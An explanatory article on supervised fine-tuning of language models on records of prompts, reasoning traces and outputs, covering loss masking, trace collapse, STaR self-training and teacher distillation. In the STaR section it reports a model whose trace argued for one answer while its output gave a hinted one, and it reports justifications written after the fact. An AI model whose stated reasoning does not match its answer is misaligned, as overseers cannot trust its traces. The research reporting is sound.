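# Supervised fine-tuning on records of prompts, reasoning traces and outputs

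## Models, reasoning traces and training records

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning records changes a language model's behavior by training it further on worked examples. Each example, or record, contains a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each. She sells three full trays and gives away 5 rolls from the fourth. How many rolls does she still have? |
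| Reasoning trace | Four trays of 12 make 48 rolls. Three full trays hold 36, and 48 − 36 = 12. She gives away 5 of those, so 12 − 5 = 7. Check: 36 + 5 + 7 = 48, which matches. |
| Output | She still has 7 rolls. |

The reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its output. The output is the final answer or action. Here it is a number, but in other records it may be a refusal, a computer program or a web search. Usually a model wrote both the trace and the output, and a selector then decided that the result was worth keeping. The selector may be a person, a check against a known answer, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score text.

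In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, to one of Google's Gemini models. They stored each question with the model's reasoning trace and solution, then cut the dataset down to 1,000 records.

The format is also used for tasks other than arithmetic. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes using records of prompts, chains of thought and outputs to teach a model safety rules, and includes a sample trace and output from a model trained this way. The prompt is a request, written in a simple letter-substitution code, for a payment method that the police cannot track. In the trace, the model decodes the request, weighs it against company policy and concludes that it must refuse. The output is a one-sentence refusal, so nearly all of the model's text is in the trace.

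### Tokens and the models that predict them

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and explains that models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

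The model's only operation is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. A trace can help with the answer because everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next. Once "48 − 36 = 12" is in the text, the last step of the rolls problem needs only a subtraction from 12.

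A reasoning trace gives the model a chance to check its own work. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model counts the r's in "raspberry" letter by letter and gets 2. When they stop it from ending the trace and append the word "Wait", it counts again and gets 3.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025) gives the standard example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because it extends the pattern of questions. An instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to answer requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

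Lambert's second example compares two real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models could supply the fact, but the further training changed how the model responded.

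A reasoning model has had further training to write a long reasoning trace before its output. OpenAI's o1-preview made reasoning models widely known in September 2024.

Strictly, a base model is one that has had no instruction tuning, but many papers use "base model" for whatever model their own training started from. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, use it for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been instruction-tuned.

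Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing model to raise the probability of chosen text. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on new text. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes each record as a triplet of question, expert reasoning trace and final answer. In its formulation, training joins the trace and answer into one sequence and raises the probability of that sequence given the question. The model therefore learns to produce the trace in the same way as the answer, and in a long record most of the tokens come from the trace.

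*Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open training recipe with 9.01 million SFT samples. Mathematics and coding-agent samples make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the tokens the model trains on, because their traces and work sessions are so long. Counting records can therefore give quite a wrong idea of how training is divided among different kinds of data.

SFT on such records can start from a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned model or a reasoning model. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes reasoning versions trained from the pretrained checkpoint, before any instruction tuning. *s1* starts from an instruction-tuned model. OpenAI began its safety training with a reasoning model that had already been trained to be helpful. The same records may have different effects in each case, since a base model also has to learn to answer prompts.

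### Pairs, preferences and prompts

Removing the middle row of the table above leaves a plain prompt-answer pair. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, print one problem both ways. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The plain reply gives only the answer, 11, while the other first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. SFT works on either kind, and a good deal of instruction tuning uses plain pairs. But a plain pair gives the model only the result to imitate, so the model has to do any computation leading to it without written steps.

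A preference pair differs from a record of a prompt, trace and output, although both are called triplets. The record's second and third items are the trace and output of a single response, while the preference pair's are two rival responses, both of which are needed for pairwise training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model trained on, describes SFT as imitation of one target response. It describes direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons, as using triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a less-preferred one. For the rolls problem, the pair might contain the response that ends in 7 and one that leaves out the rolls given away and ends in 12, with the better one marked.

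Prompting for reasoning is the method most easily mistaken for training on records, because the text can be identical. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples, each with an input, a chain of thought and an output, and placed them before a new question, without further training. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the share of problems solved by the largest GPT and Google PaLM models. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Smaller models of that time wrote fluent traces that made no sense.

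*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer substantially raised scores on arithmetic and logic tests, even without examples in the prompt.

Neither experiment changed the model's parameters, so the effect disappears when the examples or the extra sentence are removed. SFT changes the parameters so that the model produces a trace when given only the question.

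The prompting experiments bear on how to lay out a record. Wei and colleagues tried putting the chain of thought after the answer, and the models did about as well as with no chain. To test whether extra computation alone would help, they also had the models replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and it did not help. The benefit seems to come from written steps that the model can use when it writes the answer, which is a reason to put the trace before the output. These experiments tested prompting, not training, so they support this usual layout but do not settle the matter.

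### Why "preference dataset" is a loose name

Strictly, a preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, and *WildTrace* uses the term this way. People also use it more loosely for a collection of records that some selector preferred. This looser use needs care because a record normally contains only one response, without the rejected ones.

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to make such a collection. As Lambert describes it, a model writes many responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful cases), a reward model scores them, and SFT then runs on the top-scoring responses. Suppose four attempts at the rolls problem score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first becomes a record. The other three are discarded, usually along with all four scores, so a reader of the record can't tell how close the other attempts came.

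Responses described as "preferred" were often not chosen over alternatives. *Ministral 3* describes lightweight filtering that removed reasoning traces with poor formatting, heavy repetition or unwanted switches of language, so "preferred" there means little more than "not removed". The selection process in *s1* mainly favoured hard questions, varied subjects and long traces, and did not require correct answers. When Muennighoff and colleagues had a model grade the final 1,000 records, it judged 53.6% of them correct. In OpenAI's safety work, by contrast, the selector was a reward model given the written policies. A reader can infer very little from the word "preferred" without knowing what selected the responses and by what standard.

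Leaving out these responses loses useful information. The training organisation BlueDot explains in an introduction to the subject that SFT shows a model what to do, while training on human feedback also shows it what not to do. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the point most strongly about agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. They write that clean SFT traces often omit the failed actions, retries, recoveries and parallel attempts that could show which step made the difference. They recommend recording each item's source and the feedback used to judge it. This extra detail hardly matters for a three-line sum, but it probably matters a good deal for a model that repairs a large program over fifty steps.

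### Where SFT stands among the training stages

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses instead of a target text. A scorer grades the responses, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* explains that, with such a program, RL reinforces any trace that ends in the correct answer. If the program checks for 7, for example, RL reinforces any trace that ends in 7, while SFT pushes the model towards one particular trace.

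SFT usually comes first because RL can strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally. If no attempt reaches 7, the scorer has nothing to reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, treats SFT as the stage that brings useful behaviour within reach, and later stages as refining or correcting it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from failed and repaired training runs, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a checking program teaches judgment.

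SFT datasets have grown a great deal. Lambert estimates that InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential 2022 model, used about 10,000 SFT examples, followed by reward model training and then RL. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short run of RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps that order and includes long thinking traces in the SFT data. In *Rufus-Air*, SFT is the first of eight stages.

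The order varies, however. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then a long stretch of RL, then SFT again on about 800,000 records, most of them selected from the RL-trained model's own responses, and then more RL. Lambert reports that some recent developers train copies of one SFT model separately in different specialities, with more SFT and much RL, and then train a single model to combine them. Some models get no RL of their own. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a common route in which developers train a smaller model, the student, by SFT alone on traces from a stronger one, the teacher, using from about 10,000 to over a million examples.

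### Two questions about the records

The *s1* model took this last approach. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 records took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, from 26.7% to 50.0% without the "Wait" device. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 8 to 15, and the exact figure is not very reliable. The model improved even though nearly half of the records ended in an answer that the grader rejected, so it cannot have learned only a set of right answers.

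Does a model trained on such records learn the answers, the method, a manner of writing, or a rule that it applies elsewhere? Which properties of the dataset determine what it learns?

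## How a model is trained on one record

A dataset usually stores a record's prompt, trace and output as separate fields, but a language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens. Before training, software therefore joins the prompt x, the trace c and the output o with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the parts. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training, includes several templates. The markers differ between model families, but in each template one marker opens the user's turn, one closes it, and another opens the model's turn.

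Reasoning models need further markers around the trace. Many put `<think>` before the trace and `</think>` after it. Harmony, the format OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models, uses named channels instead. The trace goes in the "analysis" channel, which users don't see. Tool calls go in "commentary", and the reply goes in "final". In Lambert's example, the model writes in analysis that it needs to check the weather, calls a weather function for San Francisco in commentary, and reports 65°F and sunshine in final.

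With think tags, the record about the baker's rolls becomes this sequence:

| Piece of the sequence, in order | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| Prompt x, the question about the rolls | No |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the model's | No |
| Opening think tag | Yes, unless the template inserts it |
| Trace c, from "Four trays of 12" to "which matches" | Yes |
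| Closing think tag | Yes |
| Output o, "She still has 7 rolls." | Yes |
| End marker | Depends on the recipe |

The second column is the loss mask. Training software gives every token a label, and a label of −100 excludes that token from the loss. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning traces easier to monitor, applies this label to the prompt, the padding and all template text outside the model's reply, including the end marker that the template adds. The model still reads the masked tokens but isn't trained to produce them, so, as Lambert explains, it learns to respond to prompts rather than to write them.

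Other recipes train on the end marker deliberately. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes records in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it if necessary. An end marker comes straight after the critique only when the model has confirmed its answer there, so the model learns to stop once it has checked its work.

### The loss and the update

At every position that the mask leaves in, the model computes a probability for the token that actually comes next in the record. The loss is the average penalty for falling short of certainty:

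`L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here y is the trace followed by the output, N is the number of tokens counted in the loss, and y_<t is everything in y before token t. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01.

The model predicts each token from the record's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. The software can therefore compute all N predictions in one pass, and the model generates nothing during training. When people use the model later, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy training avoids this mismatch between training and use.

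The software then works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect L, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Lambert gives 0.00001 as a typical value for SFT and 0.0003 for pretraining. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model with a strong emphasis on coding, gives a peak SFT rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the pretraining peak, falling to 0.000003 by the end. Small steps limit the damage to what the model learned in earlier training, but they also make it learn new things more slowly.

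In practice, training often passes over the data several times, and each update averages the loss over a batch of records, 256 in Lambert's example. *Learning to Be Monitored* averages the token losses within each record and then across records, so every record has equal weight. Averaging over all tokens in the batch instead would give a 2,000-token record ten times the weight of a 200-token one.

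### How little of the loss comes from the output

Suppose a record has a trace of 1,900 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and an output of 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The trace contributes 950 to the sum and the output 100, so L is 1,050 / 2,000 = 0.525. The output has 5% of the tokens and about 9.5% of the loss, even though its average loss per token is twice that of the trace.

The output's share of the loss is only a rough guide to how much of the learning comes from it. A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so the push can't exceed 1 however high the loss is. If every token in the example had exactly its average loss, the output would supply about 7.8% of the total push.

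The model in this example would therefore learn mostly to write traces like the one in the record. This is consistent with the *s1* model improving even though many of its records had wrong answers. Putting more weight on the output wouldn't necessarily teach the model to solve the problem. The trace in the rolls record already contains the 7, so the model could probably predict the 7 in the output easily from the trace. Most of what the record can teach about reaching 7 is in the trace.

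Real datasets can be more lopsided than the invented one. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of image questions in which the average trace is 150 times as long as the average output, so the outputs make up less than 1% of the tokens.

The loss is uneven within the trace too. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained four models on verified solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems, using one version of the dataset with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For a model trained on the DeepSeek traces, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. Tokens with such a low loss hardly change the model. The tenth of tokens with the highest loss included many words that open a new step, such as "Perhaps", "Another",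 "Check" and "Wait", rather than the details of a calculation. So a large part of the training signal concerns when to try another idea or check a result.

A lower loss doesn't mean that a model learned more from the records. Loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, but all four models scored better on average after training on the gpt-oss traces.

Software that cuts records to a length limit removes the end, where the closing think tag and the output are. With a limit of 1,900 tokens, the invented record would lose its whole output, and the model would train on a trace that never reaches an answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* describes training without truncation. The Mellum2 developers drop samples that don't fit into their 131,072-token sequences. This is safer than truncating them, but it probably removes some of the hardest problems.

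### Reweighting or masking the trace

Perek and colleagues average the loss over the trace and over the output separately, then add the two averages. In the invented example, the averages are 0.5 for the trace and 1.0 for the output, so the output's share of the loss rises from 9.5% to 67%. They also gradually reduce the trace's weight by half during training, which would raise the output's share to 80% if the losses stayed the same. They count the closing think tag as part of the output to encourage the model to finish its reasoning.

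Perek and colleagues tried this on three models that read images and text, with two tests for each. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary SFT in all six comparisons, by between 0.15 and 2.4 percentage points. Most of these gains are small. Half a point on the science test is about ten questions out of 2,017. Responses that never produced an answer also became rarer in every comparison, in one case dropping from 2.5% to 0.3%. Moving the closing tag may explain this, but they did not test it separately.

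Reweighting is easier to justify when one short label matters more than the argument before it. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a model writes an argument that a text is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, a comparison of the two, and then a label. With ordinary averaging, an error in the label could have little effect on the loss because there are hundreds of reasoning and formatting tokens, so the framework gives each part its own loss term. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reweights individual tokens across the trace instead of whole parts.

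The trace can also be masked entirely, so that the model still reads it but trains only on the output. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou et al., 2025) compared this with training on both parts. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, masking raised average accuracy on four tests from 67.0% to 71.8%, but the share of responses with correctly tagged reasoning and answers fell from 96% to zero. For Qwen3-8B-Base, that share fell from 97% to 75%. The masked loss did not train the models to write the tags around their reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the full response first, and then only on the output, gave 73.7% accuracy and kept the share of correctly tagged responses at 96%, although this version also received an extra round of training.

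Masking the trace therefore makes most sense when the model can already write one. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes training a model to decide when to intervene. The model writes the traces itself before fine-tuning, and the developers keep only those that led to the correct decision. The loss covers only the decision. The developers decided against asking for explanations of known correct answers, because those would be justifications written after the fact.

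Masks can also exclude other parts of a response from the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* masks a wrong first answer but leaves it in the input, so that the model learns to correct the error without learning to make it. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) puts the answer before the explanation, reversing the usual order, and masks the answer so that the loss covers only the explanation.

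### What the model could do before training

A base model has the most to learn from a record, including the template and when to stop. The format of the records also has a large effect at this stage. The Mellum2 developers trained an instruct model and a thinking model from the same base checkpoint and data mix. For the instruct model, they discarded the traces and trained on every reply in a conversation. For the thinking model, they trained only on the last reply and its trace, and excluded conversations that had no trace. They also split longer conversations into as many as five samples, each ending in a different reply. The instruct model trained on about 47 billion tokens and the thinking model on about 167 billion.

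The *Ministral 3* reasoning models, which also start from base models, have 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters. Their developers fine-tune them on a mixture of short and long traces, with special instructions before the long ones, then apply RL, followed by preference training. Plain SFT failed on the 3-billion-parameter model, making it brittle, wordy and repetitive, and sometimes it never stopped writing.

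The developers replaced plain SFT with logit distillation from a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2. At each position, the teacher gives a probability q for every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match these probabilities. A common form of the loss at one position is −Σ q(v) log p(v), where p is the student's probability and the sum is over all tokens v. If the teacher put all its probability on the recorded token, this would be the ordinary SFT loss. The two losses differ when several continuations are reasonable. If the record continues with "So" where "Then" would do just as well, plain SFT lowers the probability of "Then". A teacher that gives 50% to "So" and 40% to "Then" trains the student to give them those same probabilities.

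This reduced the wordiness and made the later RL more stable. The developers don't give figures for the comparison. They also found the 3-billion-parameter base more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than the two larger ones, so the failure may have had as much to do with the settings as with the model's size.

For an instruction-tuned model, such as the one *s1* started from, the reasoning traces are the main new element. Some results from Perek and colleagues suggest that a model that already reasons has less to gain. On a test about diagrams, ordinary SFT raised two models without earlier reasoning training from about 37% to 67% and 65%, and a third model with such training from 69% to 71%. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways and the third had less room to improve.

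Long traces can also be unwelcome in an ordinary assistant. When the Ministral developers added more long traces to the training data for their instruct models, the models scored higher in science and mathematics. But their replies began to include long reflections, internal monologues and backtracking, which the developers judged unnatural for general chat.

### Records with an empty or missing trace

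Many fine-tuning datasets hold only prompts and answers. A template can represent the missing trace as an empty pair of think tags or leave the tags out. With empty tags, the record still has all three parts and the loss formula still works, but the model is trained to leave the trace empty. If a reasoning model gives a probability of 0.001 to closing its trace immediately, that one token has a loss of 6.9, about as much as 14 ordinary trace tokens combined in the invented example. If the template leaves the tags out, the record is a plain prompt-answer pair, and the model learns to start its answer where it used to start reasoning.

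In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured collapse, which they define as the progressive loss of a model's ability to produce a complete, non-empty trace that software can separate from the answer. The definition does not cover the quality of the trace.

Four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 2,674 chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and an answer but no separate trace. During training, each model was tested on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics and programming. The table gives the percentage of chemistry responses with a valid trace, followed in brackets by the percentage with a correct answer.

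| Model | Before training | Empty think tags | No think tags | Empty tags, masked | Traces from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 (29) | 0 (54) | 0 (52) | 81 (43) | 99 (51) |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 (34) | 0 (51) | 0 (54) | 75 (44) | 98 (45) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 (32) | 71 (43) | 0 (55) | 62 (42) | 98 (55) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 (24) | 62 (23) | 59 (20) | 62 (21) | 24 (11) |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of around seven points, but the main effect is much larger. Two models lost their traces completely with either format, and Llama-R1-8B lost them when the tags were absent. Accuracy rose in all these cases, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the problem.

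The rise in accuracy also suggests that "collapse" may be too simple a description. The chemistry targets contained explanations, so a model that copied them would still write some reasoning, but now in its output. That reasoning seems to have been enough for these questions.

Empty think tags were not enough for mathematics. After chemistry training with them, Qwen3-8B could still reason well, but it did so less often. It wrote a valid trace for only 60% of the school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. When it did write a valid trace, it was right 98% of the time. Twist and colleagues also had a model grade 100 traces from before training and 100 from after. It judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct.

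The easiest remedy is to mask the empty think tags in the loss, so that the model is no longer trained to leave them empty. This restored valid traces to nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mathematics responses and brought its accuracy back to 96%. However, the model learned less chemistry, reaching 43% instead of 54%. Masking the prompt as well gave broadly similar results. No condition masked only the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much collapse would occur under that common practice.

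Filling the gap with traces from a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, worked very well for three models and badly for Olmo-3-7B. Olmo mostly failed differently, by starting traces without finishing them. On mathematics, nearly all of its unfinished traces ended well before the length limit, so a higher limit would not have helped. Twist and colleagues could not explain why. A lower learning rate generally preserved valid traces for longer in all four models, but also slowed their learning of chemistry. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed in the same way as the smaller one, and masking helped it too.

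Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a related loss in the same Olmo model. When they fine-tuned it on medical questions without reasoning traces, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Their alternative uses the model as its own teacher. One copy receives the question and the example answer, while the other receives only the question and writes a response. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the first, so the model learns from the example answer without being trained to imitate it. With this method, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

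Length is a crude measure of reasoning, and the experiment covered one model and one task. Olmo was also the only one of the four models in the chemistry study that did not become more accurate after training on answers alone, so the drop in accuracy may be partly specific to Olmo. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT because the model has to generate responses during training. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to use self-distillation to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does. SFT on records with written traces is a more direct way to do this.

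## Where the reasoning traces come from

Someone or something has to write the reasoning trace in every record. Developers use four main sources, and often mix several in one dataset.

| Who writes the trace | Main cost | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|
| People | Paid time for every record | Careless, thin or repetitive explanations |
| The student, through repeated attempts at each problem | Computing time, much of it spent on failed attempts | No records for problems the student never solves, and some right answers with bad reasoning |
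| A stronger model, the teacher | Access to the teacher and the computing time to run it | Reasoning in a style that may not suit the student |
| A model with extra instructions or information in its prompt, which the developers delete before training | Writing the extra text and checking the results | Reasoning that depends on something the student won't see |

### Human writers

Good explanations are hard to get, even from paid workers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined explanations that crowdworkers had written for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one version of the collection, "Rivers flow trough valleys" appeared more than 400 times, misspelling included, and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. When 20 other crowdworkers ranked explanations for the same answers, they were 74% more likely to prefer a model's explanation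 to a human one. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this preference to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people, and do not conclude that the model reasoned as well as a person.

People may be more useful as editors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese reasoning model, describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through RL alone. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read, so annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more traces in that style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The developers warn that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since the voice reflects design choices.

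### The student's own attempts: STaR

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) uses a model's successful attempts as its next training set. Its results are dated because they come from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that could barely do school mathematics, but the basic loop is still in use. The loop requires a pretrained model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples.

1. The model reads the worked examples and one of the problems, then writes a trace and an answer. It does this for every problem.
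2. Software keeps the records whose answers are correct.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the software adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a trace that justifies it. This step is rationalisation.
4. The software keeps the traces that end in the correct answer and deletes the hints from their prompts.
5. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on both groups of records. They go back to the original each time to limit overfitting.
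6. The fine-tuned model writes the next dataset, and the loop repeats until scores stop rising.

Suppose the model answers 12 to the rolls problem because it doesn't subtract the rolls that the baker gave away. Rationalisation provides the correct answer, 7, so the model can work backwards to the missing subtraction. In the notation of the previous section, ordinary attempts sample traces from p(c | x), while rationalisation samples them from p(c | x, o). The second distribution may contain useful traces that the model would almost never write without the answer.

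Without rationalisation, the model learns nothing from its failures, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new problems. On two-digit addition, one round with rationalisation raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without rationalisation and 72.5% with it. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the test of school word problems, rationalisation added very few records and raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

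The selector checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can get through. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model's output gives the correct answer, "tree", but the reason it gives is that squirrels are not small dogs. With five options, a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to find more correct answers, but this produced more lucky answers and worse models. The method also requires a model with some initial ability. It failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic.

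*EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline for repeated self-training, says that such training also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy scores don't measure this harm. The claim is plausible, because a model trained only on its successes gets no examples of justified doubt.

### Prompts that the student never sees

Rationalisation is an early case of a more general method, context distillation. In this method, a model writes a response with extra text in its prompt, and the developers delete that text from the training record. The extra text may be a hint, instructions about style or safety rules (discussed in a later section).

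*DeepSeek-R1* describes traces of this kind for writing and other general tasks. The developers prompted DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, to think before it answered. They asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user needs. In one published record, the prompt contains only a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace restates the user's need, then plans the theme and rhyme scheme in short, chatty paragraphs. SFT on such records teaches the student to reason in this style without instructions.

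A model can rely too heavily on the extra text in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues left the hints in some training prompts to keep the model able to rationalise, and the model seems to have learned that the hint was always right. When asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote a trace that supported the airport but gave the hinted answer, "train station", as its output. Deleting the hints from the training prompts removes this cue, but a model that has already been given the answer can still write a justification instead of working the problem out.

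A gain after training doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the extra information given to its teacher. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the teacher was a copy of the model that had this information, and the student had to answer without it and with thinking mode off. Turning on the teacher's thinking mode raised the accuracy of four Qwen3 students by 7.6 to 28.9 percentage points. Shuffling the extra information changed accuracy by about 2 points in the smallest model and by 0.2 points or less in the others. The students had mostly learned to think when they were supposed to answer directly, and in one case 69.9% of responses contained stray thinking-mode tokens. The students trained on their own responses, not on stored records, so the result applies to SFT only by analogy, but a developer could run the same shuffling test on a context-distillation dataset.

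### A stronger teacher: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the roughly 800,000 records from R1's training. R1 is nearly two years old and newer models have overtaken it, so the method now matters more than the scores.

| Domain | Records | Average tokens | Share of records | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
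| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| General tasks | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| Other science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

The dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them in mathematics and code records. The teacher for the reasoning records was a checkpoint of R1 from after its first stage of RL, not the finished model. It attempted each problem several times, and the developers kept only correct responses. They checked some answers with fixed rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a known answer. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The roughly 200,000 other records include reused SFT data from DeepSeek-V3, and those with simple prompts such as "hello" have no trace.

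The developers trained each student on two or three passes through the data, with no RL afterwards. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the students' scores ranged from 28.9% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. R1 scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, scored 9.3%. When the developers instead trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 47.0%.

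Creating the SFT data took about 5,000 processor-hours, or $10,000 at the developers' assumed rental price. The RL runs for R1-Zero and R1 cost $284,000, excluding the base model's pretraining. Distillation is therefore cheap for anyone with access to a good teacher.

### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

DeepSeek's experiments show that R1 was a good teacher, but they do not compare it with other teachers. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five base models, the students, separately on each teacher's traces. The table gives average scores, in percent, on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and three of the students.

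| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 72.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking has 4 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, but four of the five students scored at least as high with the smaller teacher, and the fifth scored 0.3 points lower. Across all the teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged 0.23. The OpenThoughts project had also found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher.

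The loss figures in the previous section come from the larger comparison, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026. It used correct traces from both teachers for the same set of about 500,000 problems. The DeepSeek teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Students trained on its traces had lower training loss than the other teacher's students, but also lower average scores on five mathematics tests.

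| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

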